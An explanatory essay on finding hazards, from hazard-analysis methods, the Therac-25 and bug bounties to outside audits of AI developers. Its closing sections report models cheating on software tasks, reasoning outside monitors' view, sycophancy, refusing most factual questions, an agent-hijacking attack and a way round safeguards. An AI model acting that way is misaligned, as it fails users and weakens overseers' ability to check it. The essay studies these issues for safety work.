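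Nine responsible AI professionals also looked at AHA!'s output and found harms they thought they would otherwise have missed. Some worried that they would now have to review a long list instead of writing a short one.

The evaluations of these tools measured how many harms people listed, how varied the harms were and how useful people found the software. They didn't compare the harms with what later went wrong. Researchers could make that comparison without waiting years by giving a tool only the incidents recorded up to a certain date and checking its suggestions against later failures. The RiskLens team divided its data by date this way, but used the later period only to see whether GPT-4o still preferred the system's choices.

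Developers may also find better material in local records, as the English hospital teams could have done in their own incident reports. A double refund after a bank dispute is an old retail problem that has little to do with AI, so a database of AI incidents may contain no examples. The shop's finance department probably has many on record.

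## Do structured hazard analyses find what free discussion misses?

The shop's finance staff would have recognised a double refund, but the builders discussed their agent without them and wrote down whatever came to mind. In a structured hazard analysis, a team goes through a description of the system and asks the same questions about each part. This should reduce availability bias, because the team has to consider the dull parts as well as the memorable ones.

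*The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) identifies three parts in every method of hazard analysis: a model of the system, a theory of how things go wrong, and a procedure for searching. FMEA, HAZOP and STPA differ in all three, so analysts using different methods tend to miss different things.

### FMEA

In an FMEA, analysts look for parts or steps that can fail. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, set out the steps:

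1. List the parts of the system, or the steps of a process, and what each is supposed to do.
2. Write down the ways in which each could fail, known as failure modes.
3. Describe the effect of each failure and score its severity from 1 to 10.
4. Identify the cause and score its likelihood from 1 to 10.
5. Identify how anyone would notice the failure, and score this from 1 (very likely to notice) to 10 (very unlikely).
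6. Multiply the three scores to get a *risk priority number*, and deal with the highest numbers first.

For the refund agent, "invents a policy" might score 6 × 4 × 5 = 120, and "accepts a false claim about a cheap article" might score 1 × 5 × 8 = 40. The builders would probably dismiss the false claims again, because the severity score describes a single $12 loss. Multiplying the scores can also rank a nuisance above a disaster. A failure scored 3 × 7 × 4 gets 84, while one with the maximum severity, scored 10 × 2 × 3, gets 60.

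A more basic limitation is that FMEA starts with something failing. In the double refund, the agent follows the shop's policy and the bank follows its own, so there is no failed part to list. Analysts also consider failures one at a time, so they can easily miss combinations. Wang and Wagner (2018) add that FMEA needs a detailed and stable design, which many software teams don't have until late in a project.

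Even a simple failure of a single step can escape an FMEA, as omitted doses escaped the two English hospital teams.

### HAZOP

In a HAZOP, a team looks for departures from what the designers intended. It divides the design into sections and states what each is meant to do, such as "pump methanol into the kettle at two litres a second". It then combines guide words with properties such as flow, temperature and pressure. The usual guide words are "no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "reverse" and "other than". For each combination that makes sense, such as "no flow" or "reverse flow", the team asks what could cause it, what would happen as a result, and whether the existing safeguards are enough.

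Applying the word "no" to "give the patient the antibiotic" immediately identifies an omitted dose as a possible failure. For the refund agent, the intention might be "return the price once, to the customer who paid it". "Other than" could lead the builders to consider a refund to someone else, who might have read the order number on a parcel. "As well as" could lead them to consider refunds from both the shop and the bank.

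But guide words only help a team decide where to look. The team still has to supply the knowledge, and it can easily match the words to failures it already knows about. A developer who had never heard of bank disputes might read "as well as" and think of a discount voucher.

HAZOP is also less useful when the intention itself is the problem. The agent was meant to accept claims about cheap items without requiring a photograph, so paying a false claim isn't a departure from the design. And the team can only examine what the design documents show. At the Danish distillation unit, the drawings didn't show that the drain taps would splash the operator.

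### STPA on the refund agent

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed STPA for complex systems in which accidents can happen even when every part works. Its standard guide is the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018). Analysts using STPA treat safety as a control problem. A *controller* (a person, program or organisation) acts to change something else and gets feedback about the result. It uses this feedback to form a *process model*, its picture of the current situation. If the picture is wrong, a controller that works perfectly can still do the wrong thing.

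Analysts begin by choosing the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. The shop might choose two losses: the shop loses money (L1), and a customer loses money or privacy (L2). It might then list three hazards:

- *H1*: a customer who has already got the money back can get it again.
- *H2*: someone other than the customer can collect a refund.
- *H3*: a customer who is owed a refund has none on the way.

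H1 and H2 can lead to L1, and H2 and H3 can lead to L2. Each hazard is a state that may last for some time before anyone loses anything, which gives the shop a chance to notice and correct it.

The second step is to draw the control structure. The builders set the agent's rules, the agent sends refund orders to a payment company, and the payment company moves the money. Feedback goes the other way. The payment company tells the agent whether a refund succeeded, the order database shows what the customer paid, and a weekly report shows the builders how much the agent has refunded.

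In the third step, analysts take each control action and ask when it would be unsafe. There are four types of unsafe control action. For the action "issue a refund", they could look like this:

| Type | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The controller doesn't take a necessary action | The agent issues no refund although the customer has returned the article | H3 |
| The controller takes an action that is wrong or inadequate | The agent refunds an order that the shop has already refunded | H1 |
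| The controller acts too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent sends store credit to a new email address before checking who is asking | H2 |
| The controller stops too soon or goes on too long | The agent keeps granting partial refunds after they add up to the full price | H1 |

The last step is to work out *loss scenarios*, which describe how each unsafe action could happen. In the second row, for example, the agent orders a $60 refund and the payment company pays it, but the company's reply gets lost. After 30 seconds the connection returns an error indicating that the refund failed. The agent's process model now shows that the customer is still owed $60, so the agent orders the refund again, and the shop pays $120 in total.

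The agent was right to retry a refund that appeared to have failed, but the feedback it received was false. The builders could prevent the double payment by giving each refund a unique number, so that the payment company can recognise and refuse a repeat. Their list included "the agent refunds the wrong amount", which covers the double payment in name but would probably not have led anyone to this solution.

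*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes a spacecraft that failed in the same way. The lander's legs vibrated as they unfolded, which produced a touchdown signal while it was still in the air. The computer switched off the thrusters, as it should after landing, and the lander crashed.

STPA might also have led the builders to the double refund after a bank dispute. If they had included the bank in the diagram, they would have seen two controllers that can both return the same money, with no feedback between them. But the control structure above doesn't include the bank. I drew it the way the builders would have, with only the parts they think of as their system, and nothing in the four steps would make them add another box.

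STPA has other weaknesses. Its four steps include no estimate of likelihood, so a team can end up with a long, unranked list. On the other hand, the team has no early chance to dismiss a hazard as too improbable. Beginners can also get stuck on the loss scenarios. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal procedure to help them and to reveal gaps.

### The Therac-25

A structured analysis is of little use if its assumptions exclude the main danger. The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses, and some of them died. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the accidents from lawsuits, official files and other documents.

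The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed about 100 times as much current in the electron beam, and a turntable had to move a target and a filter into the beam's path. If the higher current came on without them, the patient could receive an enormous dose. The previous model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to guard against such errors. AECL relied much more on software for the Therac-25.

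AECL analysed the machine's safety in March 1983 using a fault tree, the kind of diagram that Fischhoff and colleagues pruned in their experiment. The analysts assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and they left out any that remained. The only computer errors they considered were those that faulty hardware or random disturbances might cause.

The tree did contain a box labelled "Computer selects wrong energy". AECL gave it a probability of 10⁻¹¹, or one in 100 billion, and gave "Computer selects wrong mode" a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹. AECL justified neither number in its report. If the first number is the chance per treatment, eleven machines (the number AECL installed) each giving 10,000 treatments a year would make this error about once in 900,000 years.

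AECL had imagined that the computer might select the wrong setting, but discounted the possibility. The boxes may have done some harm, since a reader could reasonably have taken them to mean that the analysis covered software.

AECL had some basis for its confidence, since much of the software came from older machines and had run for years without detectable errors, as Computing Cases' *System Safety* explains. But Leveson and Turner report that the Therac-20 contained the same programming error that was later implicated in the deaths of patients in Tyler, Texas. Its hardware interlocks had kept the error from hurting anyone. The good safety record was therefore partly due to the interlocks, which the new machine lacked.

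AECL made a similar mistake after an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985. A typical treatment was about 200 rads, and an AECL technician later estimated that this patient had received 13,000 to 17,000. The company suspected a faulty switch but couldn't reproduce the fault. It redesigned the switch system and claimed that its analysis showed an improvement of "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. Leveson and Turner think software was probably to blame.

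That September, a consultant hired by the Hamilton clinic recommended a device to check the turntable's position independently of the computer. Canada's radiation regulator asked for one in November. AECL didn't install it at that time, and four of the six overdoses came after the consultant's report. The device might not have prevented all four, but the consultant's advice didn't depend on hindsight about them.

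*Safety analysis of the Therac-25* describes a much better analysis that AECL did later. AECL combined an FMEA with fault trees and had an outside consultant inspect the code. It assumed a software failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, which means one failure every five years for a machine used 2,000 hours a year. A single rate for every kind of software error is hard to defend, and AECL acknowledged that its results depended on the rate it chose. But the analysis led to ten hardware changes, including interlocks to back up the software's control of the beam.

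AECL had used fault trees in both analyses. The FMEA and the code inspection may have helped in the second, but the most important change was that, because of the accidents, AECL now assumed its software could fail.

STPA might not have corrected the first analysis. An analyst using it would have listed "the computer turns on the high current when the filter is not in place" and looked for causes, including software faults. STPA doesn't assign probabilities, so nobody could have written 10⁻¹¹ beside that scenario. But engineers who were sure the software was sound could still have decided that the scenario needed no further work.

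### Google's quota outage

Google has used STPA on its software since about 2021. Falzone and Treynor Sloss work in site reliability engineering, the part of the company that keeps its services running. They illustrate the method with a 2021 outage.

Google sets quotas for how much computing capacity some of its internal services can use. If a service regularly uses less than its quota, a program called the rightsizer reduces the quota to avoid wasting capacity. Reducing a quota below what the service needs would be an unsafe control action.

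Falzone and Treynor Sloss look for the causes of such an action in four places. The rightsizer may behave incorrectly, it may get wrong or missing feedback, its command may never reach the quota system, or the quota system may behave incorrectly. Google's engineers had given a lot of attention to the first, the calculation of new quotas. They understood much less about the feedback, which came from several data collectors through complicated arithmetic. If the reported usage was too low, the rightsizer would work as designed and still cut the quota too far.

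This happened to a critical service in 2021. As a precaution, Google delayed the reduction for several weeks so that someone could step in if it was wrong, but the system didn't notify anyone that a reduction was pending. The reduction took effect after the delay, and a significant outage followed.

It is a good example of a hazard that engineers could miss by looking only for broken parts, but weaker evidence that STPA finds such hazards in advance. Falzone and Treynor Sloss write that the feedback scenario "quickly jumped out" during the analysis, but they don't say that anyone did the analysis before the outage. If the analysts already knew what had gone wrong, the scenario would have stood out.

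They also say that Google has found similar problems in many other systems before they caused harm. Its analyses have each taken weeks of engineers' time and have turned up hundreds of scenarios. The company dealt with some through quick fixes and others through longer projects.

These results are impressive if most of the scenarios were real and new. But Google is judging its own programme, and the article doesn't say how many scenarios its engineers already knew about or how many would have led to an outage. Good engineers would probably find a lot of problems in several weeks using any method. To know what STPA added, Google would have to compare the results with those of a similar team that had the same time and could work however it liked.

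Google has been more open about how hard the method is to teach. In *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, Holthaus recalls that the company first used examples such as a crashed Mars lander, and engineers said they didn't see how these applied to pure software. A two-day workshop on drawing control structures was too short. Participants struggled to choose the right level of detail, and the instructors had trouble learning enough about seven different systems to give useful advice.

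A later three-day workshop on the whole method filled up within days, but only about half of those registered came. Most attendees enjoyed it but didn't go on to try STPA on their own systems. Google has since been preparing short videos with homework so engineers can start an analysis before an expert joins them.

Google got its good results with expert help. Because these analyses are difficult, a small company working only from the handbook shouldn't expect the same results.

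Still, even a simple diagram seems to help engineers. Holthaus shows a four-box control structure from a real analysis, in which the analysts immediately noticed that one controller lacked the feedback it needed to make decisions. An ordinary diagram of how data moves through a program can have dozens of boxes and doesn't distinguish commands from feedback.

### Text-to-image models and the PHASE guide

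Rismani and colleagues tried FMEA and STPA on AI systems that generate images from text. They interviewed eight people who develop or evaluate such systems and held workshops with 15 artists who use them. The lead researcher then did one analysis with each method at three stages, spending 10 to 12 hours on each, and co-authors commented on the results.

| Stage | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) |
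|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with safety filters | 14 | 16 |
| An artist using the product | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

The totals are the same, but the lists differ in content. The FMEA of the training data checked each filtering step for ways it could do too little, too much or something unintended. One finding was that a filter meant to remove other languages might also remove new English words, which often come from marginalised groups. The product might then fail to understand artists from those groups.

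The STPA also found this problem, as well as failures between teams. For example, the staff responsible for ethics might send their requirements to the product team too late for anyone to build the filters. At the second stage, the control structure showed that the product team never saw the results of the filter that checks finished images. An analyst who examined only the model would have missed both problems.

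Rismani and colleagues present this as an illustration, not a full analysis, and it can't show which method is better. The same person led all six analyses, so lessons from one could easily have carried over to the next. None of the researchers had ten years' experience in safety engineering, and they checked their results against published literature, not against later failures. They found some failures they hadn't seen discussed before, but a failure can be missing from the literature because it is unlikely or because companies keep it confidential.

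Two of the same researchers later helped write a guide called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapts STPA to AI using three cases: a program that warns doctors of blood infections in premature babies, a learning system that sets insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards.

The guide keeps the four steps but changes how analysts interpret them. Losses can include lost privacy or creativity as well as injury. Analysts treat the people who collect data and train the model as part of the system, because developers can control data collection and training better than what a model learns. They also look for scenarios in which an update or a new use gives the model abilities that the existing safeguards don't cover.

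A hospital's rules can also change who is in control. Doctors who are free to ignore the infection warning decide how to use it, but if the hospital requires them to act on every warning, the program in effect controls them. A test of the program's accuracy would give the same result under either rule, but a false alarm would be more dangerous where doctors have to act on it.

The researchers tested the guide with students in a graduate course and used their comments to improve it. None of the three cases involves an AI agent, and the paper doesn't compare the hazards analysts find with and without the guide.

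Few other studies of AI systems fill this gap. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with machine learning, mostly vehicles, ships and robots. Only two covered how developers had built the system as well as how it operated, although a fault in a trained model often begins in its data or its training. The paper proposes a version of STPA that includes these stages, and compares it with the ordinary version by how much more its diagram contains. A bigger diagram will nearly always produce a longer list of hazards, so this comparison is weak evidence that the extra hazards matter.

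In 2025 Mylius applied STPA to a published sketch of a safety case for an AI agent, and concluded that the method can identify causes that an unstructured analysis may miss. But this was one analyst's work on one example, and nobody did an unstructured analysis of the same system with the same effort for comparison.

### Controlled trials

The best controlled comparison is a small one, *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015), in which 21 students at the University of Stuttgart worked in three groups of seven. Each group used fault trees, FMEA and STPA once, each time on a different system (train doors, anti-lock brakes or an aircraft's collision warning). They had up to two hours per analysis to list safety requirements, the rules the software must follow to be safe.

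| Method | Share of all requirements found | Share of types of requirement found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |

STPA did best on both measures, and the differences in the number of requirements were statistically significant. It also took the longest. The students found about 36% more requirements with STPA than with FMEA but spent 23% more time, so they found only about 10% more per minute.

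The first column, which Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call recall, gives each group's share of the requirements that the three groups reported. Recall normally means the share of everything there is to find. The three averages add up to 100%, which would happen only if no two groups ever found the same requirement, or if the researchers counted a shared requirement once for each group that found it. The second seems much more likely. If so, the figures show which method produced the longest list, and a group could have raised its score by splitting one requirement into two.

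The students reported their results as groups, so there were only nine analyses, three for each method. Wagner has also promoted STPA for software development, so it would be useful for researchers with no preference among the methods to repeat the study.

Supporters of STPA often cite another comparison, in which Leveson and colleagues analysed an aircraft's wheel brakes and found hazards that the aviation industry's standard process had omitted, particularly ones involving software and people. This is useful evidence of what the method can find, but Leveson invented the method and led the work.

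Researchers don't agree on how to score such comparisons. In *Comparing capability of scenario hazard identification methods*, Seligmann, Zhao and colleagues note that no effective measure is readily available. They propose one based on how much the interactions between people, equipment and procedures contribute to an accident scenario, and try it on three analyses of a heat exchanger's start-up. Their measure may be fair for accidents that arise from interactions, but it would undervalue a method that is good at finding simple equipment failures, such as a broken valve.

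None of these studies included a group that simply talked about what could go wrong, so strictly speaking, nobody has shown that FMEA, HAZOP or STPA finds more than free discussion does in the same time. A systematic search probably adds something, especially for feedback and for routine steps that people forget. But we can't estimate the size of the benefit from the students' results, and the students had no list of real failures to compare their requirements with.

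### Who draws the diagram?

All three methods begin with a description of the system, usually written by the people who built it. If they leave something out, it gets no row in the FMEA, no guide words in the HAZOP and no arrows in the control structure. The analysis can then cover everything in the description and still miss a hazard involving what was left out.

Defenders of STPA can reply that it is meant to expose such mistakes. Thomas's earlier *STPA Introduction* (2020) includes flawed assumptions among the causes of accidents that the method can help people anticipate. Anthropic's cybersecurity tests are a fair case for judging this reply. Anthropic and Irregular both believed that the tests had no internet connection, so a diagram of the model and its fictional targets would have shown no path to a real company. But if an analyst had also drawn the two firms and asked what feedback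 each had to confirm that the connection was closed, the analyst would have found that neither was checking.

The method could therefore have exposed the assumption, but only if the analyst had already decided that the firms were part of the system. The PHASE researchers acknowledge that analysts who are free to include social factors are also free to leave them out, and suggest that several analysts with different backgrounds do the work and compare their lists.

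Analysts' backgrounds matter more than their number. The two British defence contractors worked separately but in much the same way, and their final lists largely overlapped. If the shop wants a second opinion on its refund agent, it could ask a finance clerk, who would probably start with the bank, to draw the control structure before seeing the builders' version.

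## What do outside reviewers find that insiders do not?

The finance clerk works for the shop but is an outsider to the refund agent. Outsiders can help because they know things the builders don't, and because they usually lose nothing if a launch is delayed. Even an outsider who overlooks as many hazards as the builders is still useful if the two overlook different ones.

### The arithmetic of correlated misses

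Suppose that two reviewers each miss 30% of a system's hazards. If their misses are independent, both of them miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. If their misses are correlated, the share that both miss is

*m*² + *ρ* × *m*(1 − *m*)

where *m* is the share that each reviewer misses and *ρ* is the correlation, which is 0 for independent misses and 1 for reviewers who always miss the same hazards. With a correlation of 0.5, both miss 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 19.5%, more than twice as many.

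| Correlation | Hazards that both miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 14% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 35% |
| 1 | 30% | 0% |

A less skilled reviewer can be the better choice if their misses overlap less with the team's. If the team misses 30% of hazards, adding an outsider who misses 50%, independently of the team, leaves 15% unfound (0.3 × 0.5). Adding a colleague who misses only 30%, but whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the team's, leaves 19.5%.

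Keeping reviewers apart doesn't make their misses independent. The two teams in the earlier example with 50 easy and 50 hard hazards never spoke, but their misses had a correlation of 0.64.

### Programs that failed together

Software engineers once hoped that working separately would be enough to keep programmers from making the same mistakes. In *N-version programming*, several people write the same program independently, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the answer most of them give. The Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps.

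Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program to decide whether radar echoes came from a threatening missile, and told them not to discuss the work with each other. Every program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

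The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 gave the right output on more than 99.9% of the tests. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same test about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). This actually happened 1,255 times, and on two tests, eight programs failed together.

The students came from two universities, but every shared fault the researchers analysed appeared in programs from both. One task was to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student remembered the first case and forgot the second. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with other programs.

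Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They don't blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to clean up. They also warn that they studied only one problem, and that the result doesn't make N-version programming useless.

Programs written by AI coding agents also share mistakes. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of them produced a program that passed the first 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of the million tests, compared with 115 expected by chance. Many made the same geometrical mistake when checking whether three points fit inside a circle. This mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' agents.

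Majority voting still helped. On average, a single program failed 387 tests and a group of three failed 131. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of the single-program failures, and two good programs can easily outvote a bad one. Voting removed the mistakes that one program made alone but kept the ones that several shared. The worst groups of three each failed 419 tests, probably because at least two members had made the same geometrical mistake.

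These correlations may not carry over from writing programs to looking for hazards. But a developer who has a second AI model check the first one's hazard list can't assume it will catch most of what the first one missed.

### How many reviewers are enough?

Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, studied how the number of problems found grows as more people look. They used 11 evaluations of user interfaces, in which either specialists inspected a product or experimenters watched people use it. The results fitted a simple formula:

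Found(*i*) = *N* × (1 − (1 − *λ*)^*i*)

Here *N* is the total number of problems, *i* is the number of reviewers or test users, and *λ* is the chance that one of them reveals an average problem. Each new person reveals the same fraction of the remaining problems, and so finds fewer new ones than the person before. The average *λ* was 0.31, but for one large office program it was only 0.12.

| Reviewers or test users | Found if *λ* = 0.31 | Found if *λ* = 0.12 |
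|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 12% |
| 2 | 52% | 23% |
| 3 | 67% | 32% |
| 5 | 84% | 47% |
| 10 | 98% | 72% |

A team that has read only the middle column might stop at five. Experimenters watched 15 people use the office program and recorded 145 problems. Of these, 76 came up with only one person each, so others probably remained unfound.

The formula also assumes that reviewers work independently and that every problem is equally likely to be found. For the 50 easy and 50 hard hazards, the average *λ* is 0.5, so the formula predicts that five reviewers will find 97%. They would actually find about 70%, because nearly all the remaining hazards are hard to find.

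Nielsen and Landauer compared three kinds of reviewer on a telephone banking system. A person without usability training found 22% of the known problems on average, a usability specialist found 41%, and a specialist who also knew this type of system found 60%. The curve for the untrained group levelled off at about 12 of the 16 known problems so, if that curve is right, adding more untrained reviewers would not have uncovered the rest.

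Other usability studies found much less agreement between reviewers. Jacobsen, Hertzum and John, in *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, had four evaluators analyse the same four videotaped test sessions. Of the 93 problems they found, only 20% were reported by all four evaluators, and 46% were reported by only one. *The evaluator effect* (2003), a later review of 11 studies, found that the average agreement between two evaluators ranged from 5% to 65%.

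Low agreement is a good reason to invite several reviewers, but it doesn't show that each of them found real problems. The 2003 review also points out that vague criteria let evaluators count almost anything as a problem. An item on only one list may be a rare insight or a false alarm.

### What bug bounties add

In a *bug bounty*, a company pays outsiders who report security flaws in its products. Bug bounties provide some of the best evidence on outside review, because companies record who reported each flaw and whether it was real.

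In *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Reward Programs* (2013), Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner examined three years of bounties for the web browsers Chrome and Firefox. Google spent about $580,000 on 501 bounties for Chrome (roughly $1,160 each), and Mozilla spent about $570,000 on 190 for Firefox (roughly $3,000 each). Threatpost's *Researchers Find Bug Bounty Programs Pay Economic Rewards* quotes their finding that these programmes accounted for 28% of the patched flaws in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's.

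Chrome's bounties cost an average of $485 a day and Firefox's $658, while one employee on a browser security team would cost about $500 a day, according to Network Computing. These figures somewhat favour the bounties because they leave out the wages of staff who check outsiders' reports. Browsers are also easy for outsiders to test, since anyone can download them and much of their code is public.

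*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) compared what insiders and outsiders had reported. Outsiders had sent 48% of the 25,358 valid reports collected for Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, and 30% of the 6,066 collected for Firefox.

Insiders and outsiders found significantly different types of flaw in different parts of the browsers. In Chromium, insiders most often reported programs reading or writing outside their assigned memory, while outsiders most often reported programs using memory they had already released. Atefi and colleagues conclude that outsiders complement the companies' own staff.

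Part of the difference comes from where people looked. In Chromium, 79% of outsiders' reports concerned versions released to the public, compared with 50% of insiders'. Insiders might have found some of the outsiders' flaws later. But few people seem to have looked for the same flaws, because a second person independently reported only 4% to 12% of them, depending on browser and version. The true overlap is probably higher, since companies fix many flaws within days, which leaves others little time to find them.

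Outsiders' priorities can also differ from attackers'. Atefi and colleagues identified 55 flaws that attackers had exploited, 18 of them in Firefox. The Firefox component that attackers exploited most often rarely appeared in outsiders' reports. With so few cases, this could be chance, but bounty hunters have an obvious reason to look for the flaws that pay best for the effort.

### Gender Shades

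*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, was one of the first influential outside audits of AI. They tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. With only a customer's access, they submitted 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from six countries.

All three gender-classification programs tested looked accurate overall but often misclassified darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru also found that about 80% of the faces in one standard test collection, and 86% in another, were lighter-skinned. Even independent reviewers who tested a program on these collections would tend to miss this fault.

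In 2019 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini published a follow-up that used the same photographs:

| Company | Error for darker-skinned women, first audit | Follow-up, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

The companies named in the first audit improved a great deal, while Amazon and Kairos, which it hadn't named, had high error rates in the follow-up. This suggests that publicity worked, but nobody had measured Amazon's or Kairos's earlier rates, so they may have been improving too. The named companies could also have tuned their programs to the kind of photograph used in the audits. Amazon disputed the follow-up, arguing that the researchers had tested a different function from the face matching it sold to police.

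### Rival companies and government testers

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models through an API, with some safety filters relaxed. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that no model seemed seriously misaligned, but that OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than its o3 to help with misuse. Models from both companies were sometimes sycophantic. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, which avoided mistakes but made the models less useful.

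It's hard to tell how much of this the developers had missed. OpenAI knew about sycophancy, because it had withdrawn a flattering version of GPT-4o that April. It said that GPT-5, which it released shortly before the results came out, was better on sycophancy and misuse, but it would have done much of the work on those problems anyway. The reviewers are also rivals, who may want to embarrass each other or go easy on each other in the hope of similar treatment.

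Government testers have found more specific faults. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI had given CAISI early access so that its testers could understand the system. They found two new security flaws and combined them with a way of hijacking the agent to take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day. The attack required expertise in both ordinary software security and AI agents, which a developer may have in separate teams.

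When the UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI gave it unreleased versions of the safeguards and models with some protections removed. The institute sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded to some by changing its software and to others by retraining the filters. The institute also found a general method of getting past Anthropic's safeguards, and Anthropic says it responded by redesigning the safeguards' structure instead of blocking only that method.

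In these cases, outsiders found faults that the developers then fixed, which the exchange between the two companies doesn't clearly show. But the cases come from accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic published in September 2025, and neither company had much reason to publicise a finding it had decided not to act on.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, which later investigated the Hugging Face attack, has reviewed both Anthropic's models and the company's arguments that they are safe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the company's models posed a very low but not negligible risk of *sabotage*, in which a model acts on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report in October 2025 with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR.

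Anthropic gave METR unredacted drafts, a draft of the internal review and interviews with key employees for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR also asked whether any employee had reported concerns as a whistleblower, which could reveal warnings that had not reached the report. METR mainly objected that Claude Opus 4 could do some harmful reasoning without writing it down where monitors would see it. An early version of the review raised 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The final version raised 9 minor and 3 significant ones, partly because Anthropic had changed its report.

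METR reviewed a second sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, in early 2026. It received the unredacted text on 11 February, asked more than two dozen questions and sent back a draft two weeks later. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) identified several gaps:

- Anthropic had relied on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could soon be made to replace an entry-level researcher. But five had first said that it was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have put pressure on them.
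- The model had misbehaved in ways that Anthropic's alignment assessment didn't catch. For example, METR found it cheating on long software tasks in more than 10% of runs.
- Anthropic had dropped an assumption that appeared in its 2025 report, that no other major AI developer uses Claude at scale. If one did, and had weaker safeguards, a model could do more damage there.

METR didn't need secret information to find the first of these. Anthropic had published the original answers in the model's system card, and METR compared the two documents. After Anthropic revised the report, METR withdrew two significant issues and six minor ones.

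In May, METR (2026) published a more critical review of another part of Anthropic's risk reporting, which covered whether models could automate research and development. Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it, which is the kind of omission that matters most for a hazard list. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the report.

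METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion in all three reviews. Anthropic may well have been right each time, but METR's staff and Anthropic's safety researchers belong to the same small field and read much of the same work, so they may share some blind spots. METR also said it would have been less confident about Opus 4.6 if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence no one has when deciding whether to release a model.

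METR advised Anthropic to have several different language models check its training environments for bad incentives, ideally with people verifying the results. The coding agents often made the same mistakes, so the human check may be more important than using different models.

### What the developer controls

A company that invites reviewers usually chooses who they are, what they may examine and how long they have. Suppose the online shop hires a security firm and asks it to test only the refund agent's chat. The testers would probably discover that anyone with an order number can collect store credit, because they are used to looking for ways to steal. They would be unlikely to find the double refund after a bank dispute, since the bank is outside their scope. If the shop then announced that experts had tested the agent, customers could not tell that the test had left out bank disputes.

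Anthropic could veto publication of METR's 2026 sabotage review, which METR wrote under a nondisclosure agreement. In the end, METR reworded only one minor issue, to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. But readers see only the reviews that a company has allowed, so they can't tell whether any company has blocked a more critical one. METR wants future agreements to let companies remove sensitive details but not stop publication.

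A developer can also decide not to have a review. Zvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the company's August 2026 report but hadn't. Reviewers also depend on the companies in other ways. METR says AI companies have given it access to models and free use of them for its research, benefits that a very hostile reviewer might lose.

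Developers have good reasons for some restrictions. Details of training could help competitors, and details of safeguards could help attackers. Outside access also creates another way for a model or users' data to leak, and answering dozens of questions takes time from people who could be fixing problems. METR examined five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its 2026 report. It agreed that publishing them would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without helping the public understand the risk much better.

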